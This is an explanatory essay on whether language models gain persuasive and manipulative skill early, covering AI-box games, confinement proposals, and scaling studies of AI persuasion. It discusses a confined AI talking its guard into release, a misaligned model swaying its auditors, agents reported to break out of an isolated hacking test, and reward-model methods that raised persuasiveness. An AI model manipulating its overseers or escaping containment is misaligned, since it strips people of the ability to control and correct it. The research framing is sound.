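# Persuasion and manipulation as an early skill of AI trained on human text

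## The claim and the terms it needs

Language models are AI systems trained first to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. People use them to answer questions, draft letters and write software, and researchers have begun to study how well they change people's minds, partly out of concern for AI safety. A system trained on speeches, sermons, sales copy and love letters might become a fluent persuader before it can do much else that is dangerous. An AI that played chess or steered a robot arm without using language would seem to have no comparable way to influence people.

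That worry bundles together four separate steps:

- Source: training on human text produces persuasive skill.
- Order: the skill arrives before other dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or carrying out plans that take months.
- Contrast: AI agents that neither read nor write language lack this way of influencing people.
- Consequence: a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend), or a person using an AI, could do serious harm through persuasion.

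None of these steps follows from another. Computer code is text too, so a model could learn rhetoric and hacking from the same training at the same time, in which case the source step would hold and the order step would fail. Persuasion might also come early for a reason that has little to do with reading, since a developer can pay people to chat with a model, ask whether it persuaded them, and train on their answers. The contrast step is doubtful if a system that only ranks posts in a news feed can shift what people believe, however well language models argue. The consequence step does not require persuasion to arrive early or to work through a channel unique to language, since a persuasive model that arrived years after capable hacking tools could still swindle pensioners. It does require that changed opinions lead people to act differently in ways that matter, which the other three steps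 do not establish.

### Who made the claim, and in what form

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, made an early version of the claim in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), which covered much more than language models. He listed analysers that test which messages work, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, coaches that advise a human persuader, drugs that make people suggestible, and trick inputs that would probably work on AIs but not on humans. He argued that persuasion does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across nearly all mental work). Weak versions of most of the tools already existed, and language modelling seemed to be advancing faster than the rest of AI.

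His forecast was still fairly mild. He expected "gradual and slow" progress, improving defences, and some deterioration in society's ability to reason together as a result. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In his account, most of the damage comes from followers of human ideologies using the tools to strengthen existing members' commitment and win new members, without any AI needing goals of its own. A year later, in a comment under the post, he was still unsure whether chatbots would ever become a big deal.

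*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) sets a very high bar for "highly competent persuasion". A person is told that they are about to talk to an AI that may lie to them and can fake video, and they can then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI qualifies if there is about an even chance that the person comes away trusting it above other sources of information for the next few days. Barnes also describes two milder cases. One is a companion bot that after some months influences its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and the other is an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user lets it filter the news.

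Her argument for the order step is based on how far ahead a system has to plan. A model can learn to persuade from conversations that last minutes or hours, by imitating skilled humans and getting quick feedback on each attempt. Training it to act in the world over months or years is much harder. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice conversations at $20 an hour. But she also gave two reasons to doubt that people are easy to manipulate. Our ancestors lived among people who stood to gain by manipulating them, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to do it, and political canvassing appears to have small effects. As evidence the other way, she mentioned charismatic humans and the AI-box experiments, in which a person playing a confined AI tried to talk someone into letting it out.

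Barnes is known as a proponent of the claim, but her estimates were fairly low. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would become technically possible at least a year before AI systems could do long-range strategic planning, and a 30% chance each for the companion and the assistant. She called these figures "very made-up". She guessed that persuasion, as a problem separate from alignment, was perhaps a tenth the size of the standard alignment failures. She also thought her document dwelt too much on whether persuasion comes first, because the bigger risks might lie in a world where alignment had been solved in some narrow sense but people still could not protect their deliberation.

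Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have strange results. In the post, he did not explain why persuasion would come first or say when. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

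Kokotajlo, Barnes and Altman each say that persuasion comes early, but they compare it with different things. Kokotajlo compares it with other kinds of transformative AI, Barnes with long-range planning, and Altman with general intelligence beyond the human level. None of them ranks persuasion against hacking or help with biological weapons, and the order step needs that ranking. Altman could turn out to be right even if models became dangerous hackers years before they became superhuman persuaders.

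None of the three relies mainly on what the models have read, either. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the neural-network methods behind today's AI, states the source step most plainly. In a CBS News interview, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), he responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch off a malevolent system. He said such systems would be able to manipulate people because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. Schwartz, in *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, quotes him as later saying that a model has "learned all those manipulative skills just from trying to predict the next word". Hinton is inferring this from the contents of the training text. The inference may well be sound, but it is a different kind of support from an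 experiment that compares models with different training.

For the consequence step, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that a misaligned system could sway the judgement of the people who audit it. They also worry about campaigns, lobbyists and scammers using AI to persuade. In those cases the AI does what its user wants, so alignment in the usual sense doesn't protect the victim.

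### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The most careful vocabulary for this subject comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. They class an imminent threat of violence as coercion and exclude it, because it leaves the person no room to resist.

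On their account, persuasion is rational when it works by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulation when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off may manipulate that user without saying anything false.

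These definitions concern the method of influence, whatever its result. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who, for good reasons, persuades another person to feed a child a nutritious meal, when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The persuasion is rational, but the outcome is bad. Manipulation can also end well, but on many philosophical accounts it still wrongs the person because it bypasses their judgement.

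The distinction is hard to apply in practice. In the same paper's example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Sorting the coach's sentences by method would not be difficult. But suppose the coach drops the shaming and cites only true studies, leaving out every one that found a smaller benefit. Each sentence then passes as evidence, but the selection misleads. Whether this counts as misrepresenting information depends on what the client could reasonably expect to hear, and the definitions do not settle it. This is close to the normal case for language models, since a model instructed to argue one side will usually pick facts that support that side.

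Intention is another difficulty. Between people, deceiving someone ordinarily means trying to mislead them, and it is far from clear that a language model tries to do anything. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a definition that avoids this problem by counting any output as deceptive if it is false or leads to false beliefs, but under that definition an honest mistake is also a deception. El-Sayed and colleagues instead ask whether an AI output is likely to convince, and by what means, and leave open what the system intended.

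### Training, and what a model can do as against what it tends to do

A language model acquires its abilities in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. Training then adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. Fortune (2026), in an excerpt from a book by Robert Wright, describes models that start without anything like a dictionary and end up handling language skilfully, with their own way of representing meaning. To predict the next line of a begging letter or a lawyer's closing speech, it helps to have some understanding of how people persuade.

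Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model converses, reasons and follows instructions. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward the answers that people or automated checks rate highly. Barnes also saw a risk in this stage, because a model that learns from naive customer feedback will tend to tell customers what they want to hear. So when a finished chatbot is persuasive, the skill may come from the human text, from the later training, or from both, and we cannot tell which from the chatbot's performance alone.

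Capability means what a system can do when instructed, and propensity means what it tends to do unasked. Most experiments on persuasive strength measure capability, because the researchers tell the model to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests something in between, which is whether a model will attempt persuasion when the topic is harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so when asked to persuade a user to join ISIS.

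In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to measuring propensity. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, and in some conversations also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In others they left out the tactics and told it not to deceive. They supplied the goal in both cases, so the test doesn't show what a model does when nobody has asked it to persuade. They also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

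### How to read a persuasive effect

The first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues used the usual design. People rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader or a human one, or to a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something neutral. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, people rated the same position again.

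Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the conversation. The control group shows what changes would have happened anyway, for instance because people answer a question differently the second time they see it. Preregistration means the researchers filed their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which stops them from searching the results for a favorable comparison.

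Suppose that after the conversations the control group averages 50 and the group that talked to the AI averages 58. Then:

persuasive effect = 58 − 50 = 8 percentage points

A paper might report this as 8 points with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.5, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. An interval that excludes zero makes chance an unlikely explanation.

It is tempting to read 8 points as 8% of people converted. That would be a mistake, and a large one. Say that anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, and consider three ways in which the average could go from 50 to 58:

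| What happens | Share who cross from opposition to support |
|---|---|
| Half start at 20 and half at 80, and everyone moves up by 8 | 0% |
| Eight people in a hundred jump from 0 to 100, and nobody else moves | 8% |
| Ninety in a hundred start at 46 and ten at 86, and everyone moves up by 8 | 90% |

The effect is the same in every row. How many people change sides depends on where they started and how unevenly they moved. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues the AI's average effect was around 13 or 14 points, yet 48% of the people who had opposed a position and then talked to the AI ended up supporting it. (That 48% is a raw share, with no control group subtracted, so some of those people might have drifted across anyway.)

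Effects from different papers are also hard to compare because the control groups differ. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group read information cards that already favoured one side, so the effect is what a conversation adds to reading those cards. If the control group has small talk instead, the effect includes everything that people learned from the AI. The same persuader could easily score lower in the first design than in the second.

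Barnes pointed out in 2021 that a rating taken right after a conversation records only what a person is prepared to say at that moment. The view they express may fade within days, or may never have guided their behavior. Follow-up surveys can detect fading, but to measure behavior, researchers have to observe what people do, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they asked participants to commit money.

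## The AI-box argument about a text-only channel

The AI-box experiments that Barnes mentioned grew out of a proposal for keeping a dangerous AI harmless. Its programmers would build it on sealed hardware and let it communicate only with them, by text, until they felt sure it was safe. It could answer questions but not physically act on the outside world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, a post to a mailing list, replied that the weak point is the human. He argued that somebody has the power to open even a good box, and a mind that thinks faster and better than any human could make that person want to. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had argued something similar in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He suggested that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would sooner or later give them helpful advice that happened to set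 him free. Yudkowsky's claim was bolder, because Vinge's jailers never decide to release the prisoner, while Yudkowsky's gatekeeper knows what the AI wants, has already resolved to refuse, and still chooses to open the box.

People told him they could not imagine any words that would do this to them. He offered to test their claim by playing the AI himself.

### The games

In the test, two people talk over a private chat channel for at least two hours. One plays the AI, and the other, the gatekeeper, decides whether to let it out. If the gatekeeper still refuses at the end, the AI player pays a small sum. With Yudkowsky playing the AI, Nathan Russell let him out in a $10 game in March 2002, and David McFadzean did the same in a $20 game that July.

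Before those two games the players had agreed on nothing except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards, though he says he had kept to the AI's side of them both times:

- The AI player may lie, and may promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The release must be voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count.
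- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, without consulting anyone, but may resist by any means, including ignoring good arguments and dropping out of character.
- If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has made, the AI player decides how the test comes out.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both consent.

In theory, the gatekeeper can hardly lose, because he can type "no" every few minutes and collect his $10. McFadzean had to listen for only two hours, so he could have stopped then and won, but he kept talking. Yudkowsky told the mailing list a few days later that the game had lasted around four hours.

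Yudkowsky describes three later games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People who had heard about the first two games offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing the AI. He checked that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of the three games and lost the next two, then stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Across all five games, he won release three times.

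Other players report mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage reported one win on each side. He held out as gatekeeper against one opponent and got out as the AI against another, who used the name SoundLogic. He had lost a game that January, and a few weeks after his wins he reported two more losses. He called the AI's task "ridiculously easy", but he also told gatekeepers that they should win by default, and he knew of hardly any AI victories besides his own and Yudkowsky's. When asked later whether the release still seemed right, SoundLogic said that after some thought it did not.

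*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024) describes a more recent game. The gatekeeper, datawitch, was certain beforehand that losing to a person of roughly equal ability was impossible, but gave in after about four hours. The opponent was a housemate, and no money was at stake. In the comments, one reader recalled winning easily as gatekeeper around 2015. Another suspected publication bias, since gatekeepers who win as expected have little reason to write about it. A third offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could get past him, and predicted that nobody would accept.

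### What the games are evidence of

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", in large part because he kept the transcripts private. He explained in July 2002 that he did this so readers could not look at the winning argument and assure themselves that it would have failed on them. The response to a later game supports his concern. After *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) described the game, a reader replied that someone really worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what that gatekeeper did.

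But the reader may have been right, and could raise the objection only because the text was published. Without the text, an outsider cannot tell whether a gatekeeper met an argument that would move a real guard, let the AI out to publicise the dangers of AI, or got tired. One critic asked at the time what would stop the AI player from cheating. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has to announce the release, so the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. That protects the gatekeeper, but the two players could still collude to deceive the audience. Outright collusion seems unlikely, though, because a player who arranged his wins would probably not have gone on to lose two games. There is also a partial check on the game between Tuxedage and SoundLogic, because a third person said they had read the logs and that the players had followed the rules.

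A more ordinary worry is that the gatekeepers weren't trying very hard. Hal Finney (2002), replying on the same mailing list, admired the result but wondered how committed they had been, and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to show how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. Giving in cost them $10 or $20. They were the right opponents if the aim was to change their minds about boxing, but a poor sample of the guards an AI laboratory might appoint.

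Yudkowsky lost two of the three games he played with thousands of dollars at stake. The one gatekeeper he beat later wrote that he had set out not to care about the money, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could win against anyone with a real outside reason to hold firm. *AI-box experiment*, an article on a sceptical wiki, instead attributes Yudkowsky's overall record to allegiance, saying that he beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. Five games are too few to tell the two explanations apart. The article also quotes Russell Wallace, a gatekeeper who held out, as saying that he treated the question of release seriously throughout but was never on the verge of agreeing.

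Defenders of the experiment reply that it never had to be a fair sample. It only had to show that release is possible. If a human being can sometimes talk his way out, a stronger mind should manage it at least as often:

chance that a superintelligence gets out ≥ chance that a human player gets out > 0

This is a good argument against someone who says "no words could ever persuade me", because datawitch made the same prediction about their own mind with complete confidence and was wrong.

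The argument is much weaker as a claim about real confinement. A gatekeeper in the game knows that typing the words will free nothing dangerous, and a guard who believed that the release might kill everyone could be far harder to persuade. datawitch answered this by listing ways in which the game is harder for the AI: it has a few hours where a real system might have years, only a voluntary release counts, and the player is merely human. All of that is true, but nobody knows how much each difference matters, so a real AI's success rate could still be lower than the win rate in the game. datawitch claimed only "weak evidence", which seems about right.

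"Stronger" also has to mean stronger at persuasion. The human players shared a language and a culture with their gatekeepers, and datawitch's opponent also had the advantage of living in the same house. An AI that surpassed every physicist could still be clumsy with people if it had never had any way to learn about them.

One reader of datawitch's post suggested prisons as a better source of data, since prisoners and staff play something like this game every day with real consequences. The prisoners nearly always lose. Another reader objected that escapes are not that rare, citing hospital patients who had slipped away from their escorts and a murder suspect who had broken out of a Pennsylvania jail. Those cases provide little evidence about whether guards can be persuaded to open the door. The prison comparison is also limited because inmates aren't selected for their skill at persuasion.

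A low success rate could still be dangerous if the AI gets many attempts. If one conversation in a hundred ends in release and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release over 100 conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Requiring several people to agree lowers the risk. If three people must all approve a release, and each would give in one time in a hundred, the chance per attempt drops to 0.01³, or one in a million. The true figure would be higher, since an argument that persuades one of them may well persuade the others. Yudkowsky's rules allow only a single gatekeeper with sole authority. He proposed committees as a variant for others to try, so his own games tested about the weakest human safeguard anyone would design.

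### The confined persuader in academic work

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered growing AI systems inside a simulated world that lets nothing out, and concluded that no useful version of this could be secure. We learn nothing from the systems if we never look at what they do, but if we talk to them, one that is far more intelligent than we are and wants to leave will probably find a way. Chalmers therefore wanted to restrict what goes in as well as what comes out, by not talking to the systems and giving them as little information about us as possible. Even then, he thought, such a system might work out some human psychology by examining its own programming.

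*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studies an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, so cutting off all conversation would make it useless. The paper treats manipulation of the people who read the answers as one of the risks, reviews various methods of control, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. The risk of manipulation depends heavily on how much the oracle can say. An oracle that can reply only "yes" or "no" has very little room for rhetoric, though it can still mislead.

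The best-known version of the idea is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "superpowers" that would let an AI gain influence over the world. One is social manipulation, which he describes as the ability to recruit human supporters, talk gatekeepers into opening a box, and sway states and organisations. The others are intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategic planning, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom does not rank social manipulation ahead of hacking. In his account, an AI that is good enough at improving itself can acquire all the other superpowers, so persuasive power follows from general superintelligence. This does not support the claim that persuasion develops before other skills.

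These three works reason carefully about confinement but add no new data about people. After 2014, the evidence on how easily a prepared human gives in to a text conversation was still a handful of secret games.

### What language models changed

Chalmers and Bostrom both pictured an AI that becomes superintelligent first and then works out how to handle people from the little information that reaches it. A language model starts by learning from human writing, which contains a great deal about what influences people, and it converses fluently long before anyone would call it superintelligent. Training on human text therefore rules out one protection Chalmers had in mind, which was to keep information about humans from the AI. A very capable AI is also less likely to be clumsy with people, at least if it is developed from language models.

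Developers mostly did not keep their models in a box. In a forum comment, datawitch remarked that nobody even tries to use AI boxes, and that OpenAI and Google had given their models internet access within a few months of launch. Another commenter found the old assumption that an AI would be boxed a little silly in retrospect, because a company that has spent a fortune on an AI will connect it to email, calendars and household devices to recover its research costs. These are forum comments, but anyone who has asked a chatbot to search the web has seen what they describe. No model had to argue for its release, because developers connected models to users and the internet to make them more useful and easier to sell.

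Some systems still run in isolation, particularly during tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported the best-known failure of that isolation in August 2026. Supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. They did not persuade a guard to release them, and under Yudkowsky's rules the escape would not count as a win for the AI because nobody chose to let them out.

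The closest thing to a gatekeeper today may be the person who decides whether a new model is safe to release. A commenter on datawitch's post pointed out that this screening involves, at least in part, someone reading what the model has written and approving it for contact with the world. The commenter suspected that many employees of AI companies wrongly think they are immune to persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues have the same worry about auditors. It is harder for a model to persuade its way to release than it was in the 2002 game, because the decision usually passes through several people and a set of automated tests. But those people work for a company that wants to ship the product, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had promised themselves in advance that they would say no.

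## How training on text produces persuasive ability

Hinton's explanation is that a model picks up manipulative skill while learning to predict the next word. A system could presumably be good at predicting words but bad at changing minds. The argument connecting the two skills has several steps, and experiments support some of them much better than others.

### From predicting words to changing minds

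On some online forums, people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to argue with them. Somebody replies with a counterargument, and the original poster might answer "fair enough, I hadn't thought of that" or "you've missed my point entirely". A model in pretraining has to predict that answer from the earlier posts, and it will do better if it can tell from them whether the poster is about to concede.

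We can put a number on how much better. Training penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the text that actually came next:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual continuation)

Suppose that one answer in five concedes the point (these figures are invented). A model that uses only this average assigns a concession a 20% probability in every thread, and its average loss on that choice is −(0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8), or about 0.50. Suppose another model can divide the threads into two equal groups, one where the argument suits the person and 35% concede, and one where it doesn't and 5% concede. Its average loss is about 0.42. Because training lowers the loss, it favours changes that help the model predict which arguments persuade which people, even if nobody labels the threads or thinks about persuasion.

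Plenty of writing pairs an attempt at persuasion with its result. Forum threads do this unusually neatly, but trial reports also give the closing speeches and then the verdict, and novels often describe what a character is thinking while being seduced or swindled.

The model also has to predict the arguments themselves. To give a high probability to a skilled canvasser's next sentence, it needs something close to the ability to write that sentence. When a user later asks for a persuasive message, the model writes one because that is the likely continuation of the request.

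A model trained only to predict text imitates whatever it is continuing. If the text so far reads like the work of a mediocre salesman, the best prediction is more mediocre sales talk, even when the model has the information to tell that a different pitch would work better. So pretraining could easily leave a model better at recognising persuasive arguments than at producing them.

Models may also learn less about recognising what convinces people than this argument suggests. People who change their minds often don't say so in writing, and some of those who concede may only be polite. Concessions make up a tiny fraction of all text, so a small model might lower its loss more by improving its grammar. The argument gives good reason to think that training rewards understanding what convinces people, but a particular model may still fail to learn it.

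One way to check is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a network computes as it reads a conversation. Researchers have built probes meant to detect whether the person in a conversation has been persuaded, what their personality is like, and which strategy the persuader is using. If such a probe works, the network's numbers contain information about its audience, but the network might not use that information when it writes its own arguments. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the relevant numbers and see whether the arguments got worse.

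### A machine built to debate

Before large language models, a company that wanted a machine to argue had to build the parts, as IBM did with Project Debater. In February 2019 the system debated Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, in front of an audience in San Francisco. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Natarajan argued against. Most of the audience favoured subsidies at the start, but opinion moved towards Natarajan. Hackenburg and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that the early AI systems that faced professional debaters could not match the debaters' rhetorical performance.

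IBM's researchers described the design of Project Debater in *Nature* in 2021. Separate components searched a large collection of newspaper articles for claims and evidence on the topic, prepared answers to points the opponent might raise, and arranged the results into a speech. Project Debater therefore depended on human writing too, but largely as material to search. Its engineers had decided in advance that a debate consists of claims, evidence and rebuttals, and had built components to handle each.

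A language model has no debating component. It learns to write arguments in the same training that teaches it to write recipes and Python scripts, so when a general chatbot is persuasive, the reason isn't that somebody designed it to debate. We can't measure how much pretraining contributes by comparing language models with earlier systems built for debate, because the computers also got much bigger in the meantime.

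### How much a bigger model helps

Larger models generally predict text better. If persuasion comes from prediction, they should also persuade better.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested this with single messages. They took 24 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the largest being GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then the leading commercial systems. The models wrote 720 messages of around 200 words on ten US policy issues, and 25,982 American adults took part. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count went with 1.26 points more persuasive effect. For a model ten times larger, that comes to

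1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points

Gaining another 2.9 points requires another tenfold increase. Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, which was probably more than forty times its size.

The researchers then looked for what the larger models did better. They gave each message up to three points for being legible, staying on topic and arguing its assigned side. Models that averaged two points or fewer had no persuasive effect on the fitted curve. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the link between size and persuasion was no longer statistically significant. Length, readability, and emotional or moral language did not reliably predict which models persuaded. The leading models already had perfect scores, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected an "imminent ceiling" for messages of this kind. They were cautious about attributing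 the larger models' advantage to these basic skills, because neither size nor scores had been randomly assigned.

On this evidence, the small models fell short in large part because they couldn't write two hundred sensible words on an assigned topic. A subtle understanding of the reader may have played no part. But a model has little chance to use such an understanding in a single message to a stranger, since it never finds out how the reader is responding.

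*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested how well models persuade people in conversation. Its three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. They involved 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part in more than one experiment, for a total of 76,977 participations. Conversations lasted two to ten turns. GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.94 points more through conversation than with a 200-word message.

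The most useful part of the design is a control on post-training. Companies train their chatbots in different and mostly secret ways, so a comparison of commercial models mixes the effect of size with the effect of that later training. The researchers therefore took ten open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and alter, in the raw state in which pretraining left them. They trained all ten on the same 100,000 general conversations, none of them chosen for persuasion. Any difference in persuasive effect should then come from pretraining, meaning the size of the model and the text it learned from. These were the effects in the first experiment:

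| Model | Parameters (billions) | Pretraining text (trillions of tokens, or word pieces) | Persuasive effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.24 (−0.02 to 2.51) |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.68 (0.52 to 2.83) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 | 2.4 | 3.07 (1.86 to 4.28) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | 4 | 5.44 (4.45 to 6.42) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 | 15 | 5.24 (4.20 to 6.29) |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 | 4 | 4.89 (3.88 to 5.89) |
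| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 | 4 | 7.35 (6.28 to 8.42) |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 70 | 15 | 7.95 (6.80 to 9.10) |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 | 3 | 6.26 (5.13 to 7.38) |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 | 15 | 8.70 (8.09 to 9.31) |

The interval for the smallest model includes zero, so the model may not have persuaded people at all. It had trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, far more than any human could read in a lifetime and the same amount as the 4-billion-parameter model, which had an effect of 3.07. Evidently, a model needs both exposure to human writing and enough parameters to learn from it.

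It is less clear whether more text helps at a given size. Llama 3.1-8B had nearly four times as much pretraining text as Qwen1.5-7B but was no more persuasive. At around 70 billion parameters, the Llama model had five times as much text and was 1.7 points more persuasive. The two families also differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the amount of text. In the 2024 experiment, the amount of pretraining text predicted persuasion far less well than the number of parameters did.

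### Ten times the compute, or a different post-training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale as compute, the total number of calculations in pretraining, which rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Among the ten models with identical conversational training, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasive effect (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models in the study, including commercial ones, the figure was 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13). Among models that kept their developers' own post-training, it was only 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85). That interval includes the overall slope of 1.59, so size may still matter among these models, but the data are too imprecise to show it. Grok-3, for instance, had an estimated twelve times the compute of GPT-4o, but its effect was 9.05 points, compared with 11.76 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

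The slope of 1.59 gives a rough forecast for larger models:

10 times the compute: 1.59 × log₁₀(10) = 1.59 points

100 times the compute: 1.59 × log₁₀(100) = 3.18 points

Leading models at the time had an effect of about 10.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would take them to just under 14. This forecast assumes that the trend stays linear. A curve fitted the ten uniformly trained models slightly, but not significantly, better than a line did, and going from 70 to 405 billion parameters added less than a point. If the trend is flattening, the predicted gain of 3.18 points is too high.

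A study by AISI, a UK government institute, and several universities compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers assumed were the same size and differed only in post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. AISI's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, says this gap is larger than a hundredfold increase in compute would produce.

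That slightly overstates the result. The figure of 3.5 includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion training to both versions. The gap between the versions as OpenAI supplied them was 3.15 points, almost exactly the forecast for a hundredfold increase in compute. The slope of 1.83 from the uniformly trained models would give a forecast of 3.66, larger than either gap. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, but this update to a single product seems to have increased persuasiveness roughly as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would, which is still remarkable.

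The study's supplement has a cleaner comparison, between two versions of Qwen1.5-72B built on the same pretrained model. The version with the researchers' own conversational training had an effect of 6.26 points, and the developer's chatbot version had an effect of 8.68 points. By the slopes above, a gap of 2.4 points corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 times more compute. So a company's ordinary work on making a chatbot helpful can apparently also make it a good deal more persuasive, even if no one intended that.

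### Training on what works

In their second experiment, the researchers tried to make models more persuasive on purpose, by two methods.

One method was to train Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters to imitate about 9,000 conversations from the first experiment in which people had been persuaded more than their starting views and other characteristics would predict. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

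The other method used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict from a partial dialogue how far the person's view would move by the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and how the person would rate the conversation, so that it would rely less on chance patterns in the data. At every turn of a new conversation, the Llama model wrote twelve candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3.

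Why did choosing work when copying did not? My guess would be noise, if a report may be allowed one.

A person's rating can jump after a nine-minute chat for reasons unrelated to the arguments, so many of the 9,000 "successful" conversations were probably no better than the rest. The reward model was trained on failures as well as successes, so it could learn what distinguished them.

The result also fits the suspicion that pretraining leaves models better at recognising good arguments than at producing them. The reward model left the Llama models unchanged and only picked the reply participants saw from twelve that a Llama model had written. Without the reward model, the Llama model would have had no way to select that reply over the other eleven. Selection helps more when the replies differ more. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, a perfect reward model choosing from twelve will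 pick a reply about 1.6 standard deviations better than average, but if the twelve are nearly identical, choosing among them adds little. That may be why the method added only 0.63 points to commercial models, which tend to produce more uniform replies.

Barnes's 2021 estimate had allowed for 30 million practice conversations, and the reward model learned from less than 0.2% as many. She seems to have been right that training persuasion through feedback on short conversations takes few resources, although two points on a rating scale falls far short of her standard for "highly competent" persuasion.

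The most widely reported result concerns the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Using the reward model to select the Llama model's replies raised their effect by 51%, from 5.93 to 8.97 points. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 8.55 in the same experiment. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, lead author Kobi Hackenburg says that "very small, widely-available models can be fine-tuned" to match massive proprietary ones.

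But the judge that chose those replies was itself a version of GPT-4o. Someone running the small model on a laptop would also need OpenAI's service, or a substitute that the study didn't test, to get the same result. Fine-tuning the small model directly, by imitation, took it only to 6.72 points, so the study doesn't show that a small model can persuade as well without the judge. The finding is still worrying, because renting access to a commercial model is much cheaper than building one.

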